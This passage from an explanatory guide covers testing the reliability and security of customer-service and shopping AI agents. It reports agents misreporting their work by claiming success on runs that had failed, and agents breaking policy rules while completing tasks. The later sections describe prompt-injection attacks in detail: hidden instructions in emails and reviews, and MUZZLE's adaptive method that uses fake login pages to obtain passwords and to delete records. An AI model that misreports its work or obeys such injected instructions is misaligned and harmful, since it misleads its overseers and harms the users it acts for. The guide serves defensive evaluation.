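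An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed according to the final state of the simulated system. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed to have succeeded, so a grader that relied only on its closing messages would have passed those runs. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail but only 3% in telecom, perhaps because the telecom customer can check whether the phone works.

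A program alone cannot determine whether an agent promised something that the returns policy excludes, because the answer depends on the meaning of the agent's messages. Testers often give such questions to a language model, but its verdicts can be unstable. In LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, language models both write and apply the marking criteria, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) traces unreliable marks to random variation in both steps. The shop can remove one source of variation by writing the criteria itself, and can estimate the remaining error by having people mark a sample of the same runs.

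How much of a test needs a model grader depends heavily on how the rules are written. Kumar and colleagues could grade only 10 of their 100 harmful tasks with ordinary code, for example by checking whether an agent had tried to log in more than three times, and used a language model for the other 90. A shop with rules like those in the table can do most of the grading with code and use a model only for the wording of messages.

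### Checking the test itself

A test can also contain a wrong expected answer, which can lead developers to look for faults in an agent that works correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and learn the total cost of the others. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The agent made the correct changes and reported the correct total of $708, but the official grader failed it because the answer did not contain the number 1628.

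Passing a bad run is worse for a shop than failing a good one, because it hides faults. *Veritas* (2026) tested the grading of τ²-bench with deliberately bad runs. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 tasks. Runs where the agent skipped a required step or got one value slightly wrong passed about half the time. Bad runs are especially likely to pass on tasks that should end in a refusal, because a correct agent and a crashed one both leave the database unchanged. To tell them apart, the grader can require a message that gives the customer the reason for the refusal.

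Automated checks miss some errors in test tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* replayed a reference solution for each task to confirm that it worked, then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correcting. *J-tau* reports that τ-bench, even after revisions, still contains some tasks that no agent can solve and others that have no single right answer.

Before it tests the agent, the shop can test its grader with a few scripted runs of the grinder complaint:

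1. A correct run, with the clerk's approval and a refund of $64, should pass.
2. A run in which the agent does nothing should fail.
3. A run that refunds $46, and another that refunds order 4471, should fail.
4. A second grading of each run should give the same verdict.

Running a known correct solution tests the environment as well as the grader. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in its own environment, and 22 of 66 failed their tests. Without this check, faults in the environment would have been counted as failures by any agent tested there.

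### Results on τ-bench and its successors

Many customer-service tests follow the design of τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task has a customer persona, an instruction stating the customer's goal, and a database. The agent must follow a written policy, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The original has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, and 50 airline tasks. In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. τ²-bench added telecom tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a banking section in the newer τ³-bench where the agent must search a collection of documents for the information it needs.

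Agents now complete most of the older tasks. In the 9,876 leaderboard runs, eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in 78% of airline runs, 78% of retail runs and 89% of telecom runs. Their makers have since released newer models. The best score on the original τ-bench is 88.2%, according to a list published by Steel.dev, which sells browser software for agents. According to *J-tau*, the benchmark's way of combining scores overestimates some models, and the faulty tasks add error, so a lead of two or three points means little.

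A 78% success rate on single attempts also does not show how often the agent would succeed on every one of several attempts at the same task, which testers measure with pass^k. A score on an airline's policy also does not transfer to a shop with different rules. The benchmark's design is more useful to a deployer than its ranking, because a shop can keep the method and substitute its own policy, tools, database and complaints.

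### Counting only the tasks done within the rules

ST-WebAgentBench counts a run as a failure if the agent reaches the right result but breaks a rule on the way, for example by deleting a record without asking. Levy and colleagues at IBM wrote 222 tasks in copies of three business applications and attached 646 rules to the tasks. The rules cover six areas: asking for consent, staying within permitted pages and data, following instructions without inventing anything, respecting the order of precedence, resisting manipulation and reporting errors. The researchers drew these areas from safety frameworks, incident reports and interviews with ten senior people in companies.

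The main score is Completion under Policy (CuP), the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any rules. If the refund agent resolves 80 of 100 complaints but breaks a rule in 20 of those 80, its completion rate is 80% and its CuP is 60%. An agent that refuses every request breaks few rules but scores zero because it completes no tasks.

The three open-source agents in the study completed 24.3% of tasks on average, and 15.0% with every rule kept (CuP). Both figures date from 2025 and are probably low by current standards. The gap between them is more useful, because it shows that more than a third of the apparent successes broke a rule. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. These were different tasks, so the ones with more rules may also have been harder in other ways.

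CuP penalizes all violations equally, so an agent loses the same point for a missed confirmation as for a leaked customer file. A shop that adopts the score should therefore also list violations by type. Levy and colleagues do this with a separate risk ratio, which divides the number of violations in each area by the number of rules there. The benchmark is also only loosely about commerce, with 167 tasks in customer-relations software, 47 in a tool for software developers and 8 in the back office of an online shop.

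### Buying a television, running a shop

Two companies with large commercial interests in agents published tests closer to commerce in 2026. Visa (2026) tested how well models shop for a customer who has not said everything she wants. It gave each of 22 models, from 12 developers, 15 shopping tasks and three attempts at each task. In one task, the customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. She doesn't mention her budget, the video format of her family films or her interest in gaming unless the model draws them out. To pass, a model must discover every requirement and then make the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

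The models passed 57.2% of runs, ranging from 28.9% for the worst to 82.2% for the best. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents based on Gemini and Muse did best. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because finding the requirements counts towards passing. The models succeeded on all three attempts in only 34.2% of cases.

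In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of these purchases may have been right, because a run also fails if the model picks a suitable television without asking enough questions. The test stopped before checkout and payment, which Visa plans to add, so it measures the decision to buy but not whether an agent would respect a spending limit or wait for approval. The approval safeguard is the one that failed when Operator bought the eggs.

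Visa sells payment products for AI agents, so it has an interest in how the public sees them. It could benefit from high scores, which would encourage people to shop through agents, or from low ones, which would support the case for a payment company's safeguards. Visa has published a white paper and lets anyone try the tasks, so outsiders can examine the design, but others have yet to repeat the test.

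Alibaba.com, a wholesale marketplace, tested AI agents on merchants' work. Zhang (2026), in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?*, describes 107 tasks in areas such as purchasing, shipping, product listings and after-sales service. Zhang is the company's president, and the team behind the test also offers an agent for merchants. The graders check the end state, such as whether a listing went live with the right attributes. PYMNTS reported that Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 13 models tested, at 61.7%. The company has released the benchmark as open source, so rivals and customers can run it.

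Agents failed mostly on tasks that required combining information from many places. They missed a suspicious payment in a thread of 300 messages, miscalculated the full cost of importing goods and struggled with returns disputes in which the documents disagreed. That last weakness matters for the refund agent, which may have to handle complaints with conflicting information from the customer, the carrier and the order record. No model led in every category. The one that ranked first for price requests and market research fell behind in settling claims, so a shop that chose its refund agent's model by overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

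## How many test runs are enough

Even with a working grader, running each test once is a misleading basis for releasing the agent, because the model may act differently the next time it gets the same complaint. If the refund agent handles the cracked grinder correctly in four runs out of five, a single run will probably pass, and the shop will treat the complaint as solved even though one in five customers with that complaint would get the wrong result.

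Part of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Setting it to zero does not make an agent fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, lists rounding differences and the changing load on the model maker's servers among the remaining causes.

### Success in every run

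Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k.

The shop doesn't know p, so it estimates pass^k from n runs, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

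pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and n must be at least k. If the agent passes four of five runs, four of the ten ways to choose three runs include only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The shop repeats the calculation for each task and averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. In this example, that method gives 51%.

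Two agents that both succeed in 80% of runs can have different pass^3 scores. If Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^3 is 80%. One run per task cannot distinguish them, although they need different remedies. The shop can find the complaints that Agent B gets wrong and send them to a clerk. Agent A may fail on any complaint, so a clerk would have to check all its work. Agent A would benefit from retries, since it succeeds at least once in three attempts 99% of the time, but a retry doesn't help if the first attempt has already paid the wrong person.

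Real agents fall between these extremes. In Visa's shopping test, the models passed 57.2% of runs and passed all three attempts in 34.2% of cases. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of passing, the second figure would have been about 19% (0.572 cubed). Differences in the models' overall pass rates explain part of the gap, but they could raise the 19% to 31% at most. The rest suggests that individual models were consistently more likely to pass some shopping tasks than others.

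Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 passed 57.6% of runs, almost the same share as in Visa's test, but it passed all three attempts on 45.4% of tasks, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. In ten attempts, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so a developer could report either figure for the same agent.

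### What a clean test leaves possible

Breaches of an important rule may be too rare to appear in a few runs. Suppose the refund agent breaks the $50 rule with probability p in each conversation. The chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean test leaves plausible, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

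If n test runs all finish without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n runs would all come out clean less than 5% of the time. The approximation holds for large n, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After ten clean test runs, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which examines when an agent no longer needs a person to approve its actions. After 300 clean runs, the refund agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 breaches a day at 10,000 conversations a day. That is the upper limit, and the test result is also consistent with no breaches. If the shop began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, its best estimate after 300 clean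 runs would be 1 in 302, or about 33 breaches a day.

One breach in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the breach rate to about 1.6%. If the shop then changes the prompt to fix the fault, it has a different agent and has to start counting again. It also can't count runs in which a clerk reviewed each refund before payment, because the clerk may have stopped bad refunds that the agent would have paid on its own.

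Nearly perfect scores often come from small samples. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks in which an agent buys data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. With only 80 tasks, their true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, but with so few requests, its true rate of paying twice could still be as high as 28%. The researchers work for the company that runs the gateway through which they tested the models. They scored only one run per task, so the results don't show whether any model would pass the same task twice.

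### Repeated runs and new complaints

The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent draw from the conversations the agent will have after release. Thirty runs of the cracked-grinder complaint do not meet that condition, because they all concern the same problem.

Suppose the shop reaches 300 runs by testing ten complaints 30 times each, and every run is clean. The breach rate for each complaint is probably below 10%. But the shop has sampled only ten complaints, so by the formula above, up to 26% of the complaints its customers send could be ones that always cause a breach. If the shop instead ran 300 different complaints, chosen at random, once each, and every run was clean, that figure would fall to 1%.

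Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, give the general calculation. They distinguish a scenario (a set of tools and a starting state), the tasks within it and the attempts at each task. If the tester draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the uncertainty in the average success rate has two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N)

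The measured success rate is uncertain partly because some tasks are harder for the agent than others, and partly because results vary between runs of the same task. Running the same tasks again reduces only the second source of uncertainty, while adding tasks reduces both. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. A tester who treated the 400 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 14 points in either direction instead of 5.

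New tasks take more work than repeated runs, because somebody has to write the starting state and the correct result for each. Repeated runs are still needed to estimate pass^k. They are also the right way to compare two versions of an agent on the same complaints, where the shop can look at each complaint as well as the average. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training, its average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls may be due to chance, but a shop that looked only at the average would miss any real ones.

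More runs cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. The shop should draw its main test set at random from past complaints, so that common problems appear as often as they do in practice. Dangerous but uncommon cases, such as a refund tool that issues the refund but returns no response, should go in a separate set with its own results. Random sampling would include too few of them, and adding extra ones to the main set would distort the average.

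### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent can succeed repeatedly at the same task and still fail when a customer rewords the request or a tool returns an error. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
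|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How close the agent comes to always passing or always failing a task |
| | Mix of actions | Whether repeated runs use each type of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether repeated runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and other resources used vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
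| | Environment | Relative accuracy after changes to field names or data formats |
| | Prompt | Relative accuracy when the same instruction is worded differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed about 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
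| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. Agent A, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, scores 0.36. Agent B scores 1 because it either always succeeds or always fails on each task. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy.

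The researchers average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one reliability figure. They leave safety out because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They score safety separately, as one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to 26 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the tools and their data, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. They asked the agent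 to rate its confidence after each task and used a language model to judge rule violations.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many failed when the researchers reworded the instructions. A shop that tests only one wording of each complaint would miss that weakness.

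The agents' stated confidence had become more accurate, but on GAIA it was no better than before at separating successes from failures, so a deployer could not safely use it to decide which cases need a person. The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

The finding about consistency depends partly on how consistency is measured. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five, its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, while its pass^3 rises from zero to 51%. Deployers would prefer the improved agent in most settings, so they should read the consistency score together with pass^k. The sample of 26 airline tasks is also small, and the researchers used only one agent design per benchmark, which they acknowledge could affect the results. Their evidence is enough to reject the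 assumption that a more accurate model must be more reliable, but a shop still has to measure its own agent.

### What makes repeated runs differ

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency in computer-use agents. They first removed the randomness in how three small models choose words. Pass^3, the share of tasks a model completes in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. They also tested cosmetic changes to the computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Pass^3 was 61.2% when the screen stayed the same and 55.7% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes.

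Unclear instructions were a larger problem for GPT-5. When the researchers rewrote each task to state what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%, and Kimi 2.5's from 35.7% to 38.2%. The rewritten instructions drew on the benchmark's grading scripts, which a real user would not have, so the gains are probably larger than most deployers could achieve. The results still support writing rules that leave less to interpretation. For example, if a shop's agent sometimes refunds a late parcel and sometimes refuses, the shop should check whether its policy defines "late" before assuming the model is at fault.

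The agents also got up to five retries, with a simulated user who explained what had gone wrong. GPT-5's pass^3 was 63.2% with these explanations and 55.7% with retries alone. Asking a clarifying question before the refund could provide some of the same benefit without a failed attempt.

### From tested tasks to untested ones

Customers will send complaints that the shop never tested, and an agent may handle them competently while ignoring a rule it followed in the tests. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this happens partly because safe behaviour depends on the details of a task in a more complicated way than success does. For example, two customers may ask for refunds of $49 and $51. Resolving their complaints takes almost the same steps, but the rule requires the agent to pay the first and wait for a clerk on the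 second.

Slutzky and colleagues studied a simple class of control systems, such as those that keep a machine steady against disturbances. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best safe controller than in the best controller that ignores disturbances. The proof does not cover language models, so they also ran an experiment with one.

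Researchers trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks adapted from ST-WebAgentBench. The safe teacher was GPT-5.2 with safety requirements in its prompt, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the unsafe teacher was GPT-5.2 without them. On the training tasks, the small model imitated both teachers about equally well, with errors of 16.5 for the safe teacher and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the unsafe one.

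Imitation error measures how far the model's output differs from its teacher's, so these figures don't measure how often the model broke rules. The model had about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models most deployers use, and other training methods may transfer safety better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that succeeds at new tasks also follows the rules while doing them.

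In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could buy data within a budget, but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers. Testing only the budget would have missed these failures, so a shop should test each rule on every kind of task where the rule could apply, with cases just below and just above each limit. If it later lets the refund agent handle exchanges, it can learn little from the clean refund runs about whether the agent will follow the same rules when handling them.

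### Setting a release threshold

The number of clean runs a shop needs depends on how much harm one failure does and how often the agent has a chance to fail. For each type of failure, the shop can calculate:

acceptable failure rate = acceptable harm per day / (harm of one failure × uses per day)

clean runs needed ≈ 3 / acceptable failure rate

Suppose an unapproved refund costs the shop $40 on average, and the shop can accept losing $200 a day to them. That allows five unapproved refunds in a day's 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.05%, so the shop needs about 6,000 clean runs on different complaints.

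| Acceptable breaches at 10,000 conversations a day | Failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 1% | 300 |
| 5 a day | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1 a day | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 a month | 0.0003% | 900,000 |

The last row might apply to showing one customer's home address to another. Most shops don't have 900,000 different complaints to test with, so they can't establish such a low rate by testing. They need a check in the look-up tool that makes the breach impossible whatever the model does. Aviation has the same difficulty. The US regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such an error.

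A limit in the tool also reduces the testing needed for failures it cannot eliminate. With refunds capped at $50, the shop no longer has to allow for a mistaken $640 payment. Human review has a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

The shop has to set these thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score the agent achieves. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks should document their agents. They would disqualify an agent that fails a safety minimum, however high its average score. They call for more runs where mistakes would do more harm, and they grade actions by how easily someone can reverse them. Drafting a message for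 a clerk is fully reversible, for example, but moving money is not. The draft contains no evidence that banks using its method have fewer failures.

The final test also needs complaints that the developers haven't used to improve the agent. If they adjusted the prompt until the agent passed on a particular 300 complaints, that result is weak evidence of how it will handle others. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for business agents that avoids this problem. The researchers used one set of cases to choose the cut-off for accepting an agent's work without review. They then kept the cut-off fixed and used 375 other cases to calculate a 95% lower bound on the success rate. The shop has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, prompt or tools, because the old runs tested a different agent.

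A threshold calculated this way applies only to ordinary customers. An attacker can reword a request and resend it until it works, so a breach rate of 0.05% on honest complaints puts no upper limit on how often attacks will succeed.

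## Testing against hostile and manipulative web pages

The shop can't sample attacks from its records as it can honest complaints, because attackers look for whatever the agent handles worst. Testers instead measure the attack success rate, which is how often one kind of attacker, with certain knowledge and a certain number of tries, gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. Web pages can also mislead an agent when nobody is attacking it. Many shops design their pages to make people spend more, and an agent that shops for a customer reads the same pages.

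### How instructions get into the agent's input

On a product page, the shop writes the description and customers write reviews. On a marketplace, sellers write the listings and strangers reply to them. All of this text can reach the model when a browser agent opens the page, so anyone who wrote some of it can attempt a prompt injection.

The user may see nothing unusual during an attack. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to draft replies to meeting requests, and one email contains instructions, in white text the user can't see, to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published in August 2025, describes tests of attacks that use web addresses, tab titles and invisible form fields.

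The harness labels each part of the input as coming from the deployer, the user or a tool, but the model has only learned in training to give some parts more weight than others. Ordinary software can separate commands from data more strictly. For example, a database can receive a command and a customer's name by separate routes, so it never runs the name as a command. *MUZZLE*, a study of attacks on browser agents by Syros, Rose and colleagues, describes prompt injection as exploiting the lack of any such formal boundary in language models.

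A browser agent has to follow some of the instructions on a web page, so training a model to ignore all of them wouldn't solve the problem. For example, a returns form may tell visitors to enter an order number and upload a photo. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to.

### Planning an attack test

Before the test, the tester decides what the attacker wants, where the attacker can place text, how many attempts to allow and whether the attacker can change tactics after a failure. The table shows possible choices for the refund agent and for a customer's browser agent.

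| Decision | Refund agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A refund that isn't due, or another customer's order details | An unwanted purchase, a stolen password, a deleted account |
| Where the attacker can write | Complaint, gift message, attached photo | Review, listing, reply to a listing, email, a site the attacker runs |
| Attempts | As many conversations as one person could open before staff notice | Every edit of the review, multiplied by the agents that read it |
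| Adaptation | The attacker reads the agent's replies and rewords the request | The attacker runs a copy of the same agent and studies why attacks fail |

Tests have to put hostile content where a real attacker could put it. Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who could post with an ordinary user account and run a website, but could not change the code on anyone else's server. A test in which the attacker rewrites the shop's own returns policy would instead measure the danger from a hacked server or a dishonest employee.

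The tester also needs to define a successful attack. Syros and colleagues counted an attack as partial when the agent took up the attacker's goal, and as end-to-end when the agent also achieved it. The shop can use the same distinction. If the agent submits an injected request for a $1,000 refund and the refund tool rejects it, the attack is partial and the shop loses no money. If many attacks partially succeed but none causes a loss, the shop depends entirely on its checks, so it should test those most thoroughly.

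An attack also tests the model only if the model reads it. A browser agent may buy a grinder without scrolling down to the hostile review. In its most recent results, Anthropic counts only attacks that reached the model. Including unread attacks would lower the attack success rate even though the agent had not resisted them.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

The easiest test to run is a fixed list of known attacks, repeated on each new version of the agent to check whether a change has reopened an old weakness. The results are weak evidence of how the agent will handle new attacks, and the model's developer may have trained it on the known ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". It cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which describes how adaptive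 attacks bypass defences.

Syros and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University and two at Mozilla, automated an attacker that adapts. Their system, MUZZLE, works in a closed simulation of several connected websites:

1. It runs the target agent on a harmless task and records which parts of each page the agent reads.
2. A language model ranks the places where an attacker could write, according to how likely the agent is to notice them.
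3. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the agent again to see what surrounds it in the model's input.
4. Another language model writes an instruction to fit that context and tries different versions on the agent's underlying model.
5. MUZZLE runs the whole agent on the altered page. If the attack fails, a judge model works out whether the agent ignored the instruction or never read it, and MUZZLE then rewrites the instruction or moves it.

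One typical successful attack took about 15 minutes to find, and running the agent and the simulated sites used up most of that time.

The researchers tested an open-source browser agent running on GPT-4o with 11 combinations of task and attacker's goal, five times each. The agent began pursuing the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and achieved it in 18. On a simulated marketplace, where the user had asked it only to browse listings and enquire about an item, the agent removed a competitor's listing in three of five runs. Attacks worked best in replies to listings on the marketplace, and in comments and replies on the other sites, because ordinary users can add these to pages the agent is already going to read. Some attacks also spread across sites: in two of five runs, a reply on the marketplace led the agent to log in to a separate business database and delete a table of orders.

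The agent refused or hesitated when an instruction openly asked for the user's password. But when MUZZLE presented a fake login page as a step needed to finish the task, the agent entered the password in four of five runs. A tester who tried only direct requests would have concluded that the agent protected passwords.

The researchers also ran the fixed attack templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark. The templates succeeded in 20% of runs and MUZZLE's attacks in 86.7%. In ten runs on a simulated forum, the templates never worked, while MUZZLE's attack worked nine times. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. The 86.7% therefore shows how reliably its attacks work once found, not how often it finds one. The agents also ran on older models without dedicated defences, so the figures don't predict how a current product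 would perform. They do show that an agent can resist most template attacks and still be seriously vulnerable to others.

The design of the agent mattered as well as the model. When both used GPT-4o, the agent described above completed 3 of 15 attacks on a code-hosting site, and another agent, Agent-E, completed 7. Agent-E gives planning and browsing to separate components. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect when the browsing component does something else. This is a plausible explanation for Agent-E's higher count, though fifteen runs are too few to measure the difference precisely. It gives deployers another reason to test the whole agent.

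### Anthropic's browser results from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since its first pilot. The table gives the main results in order of publication.

| Published | Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios | Pilot version of the extension | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
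| Mid-2026 | Professional testers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| | | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks, counting those that reached the model | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| | | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| | | Fable 5 | | 0.3% |

Rates are comparable only within one test, because the tests changed along with the models. The November 2025 attacker combined techniques already known to work, while the 2026 tests use stronger attacks from professional testers. The higher rates without safeguards in mid-2026 therefore don't show that Claude became less safe. On the same test, Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, though Sonnet 5, released earlier, did better than both without safeguards.

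Opus 4.5's results varied widely between tests. In November 2025, the attack success rate against it with the improved safeguards was 1.4%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the same model, with the strongest safeguards from that November, failed against 16.7% of the newer attacks. Anthropic had also turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and replaced the model that grades the results, so the attacks may not explain the entire rise. Still, a customer who had relied on the 1.4% figure would have underestimated the risk from better attackers.

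By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original evaluation succeeded against Opus 5, even without added safeguards, but 3.8% of attacks in the newer evaluation did. Anthropic dropped the original evaluation because its results could no longer distinguish between models.

Settings can change the result too. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 failed against 31.5% of attempts with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. In coding tasks, it failed less often with thinking (7.0%) than without (17.4%). Deployers therefore have to test the settings they plan to use.

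Anthropic reported all of these figures itself. Willison (2025), the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", was able to criticize the pilot's 11.2% because Anthropic had published it. He argued that it was "still a catastrophic failure rate" for an agent acting without human approval. VentureBeat compared what the large developers disclosed in spring 2026. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks delivered through connected services, Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks. None of the three published a browser test comparable to Anthropic's.

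The security firm Gray Swan worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers to build a benchmark that allows some comparison between companies. It uses 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models in a competition, in scenarios such as unintended payments and stolen data. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and its own model did best. However, it tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, which would have helped them. The attacks are also fixed, so the gap might change if attackers worked on each model separately.

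### One attempt and two hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would rise to 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates rose more slowly because attempts are not independent, since nearly all attacks fail in some scenarios while a few attempts are enough in others.

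The gap between single and repeated attacks can still be very large. VentureBeat reported that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. Opus 5 resists attacks far better, though its coding results show the same pattern. Individual attempts succeeded 0.56% of the time, but in 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The attacker in that test had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

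The rate for one attempt describes the risk to a user whose agent meets one hostile page, while the rate for 200 attempts describes the risk from someone who can keep trying, for example by opening new conversations with the refund agent. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the details of the system they attack and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The shop can make repeated attempts harder still by limiting how many conversations one account may open, and it should then test with about that many attempts.

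Attacks on public pages are also repeated, because every agent that opens the page reads the same malicious review. If the attack works on 0.5% of readings and 10,000 agents read the review, that one review harms about 50 users. For this risk, testers should assess the most effective attack rather than the average one, because an attacker would post the most effective.

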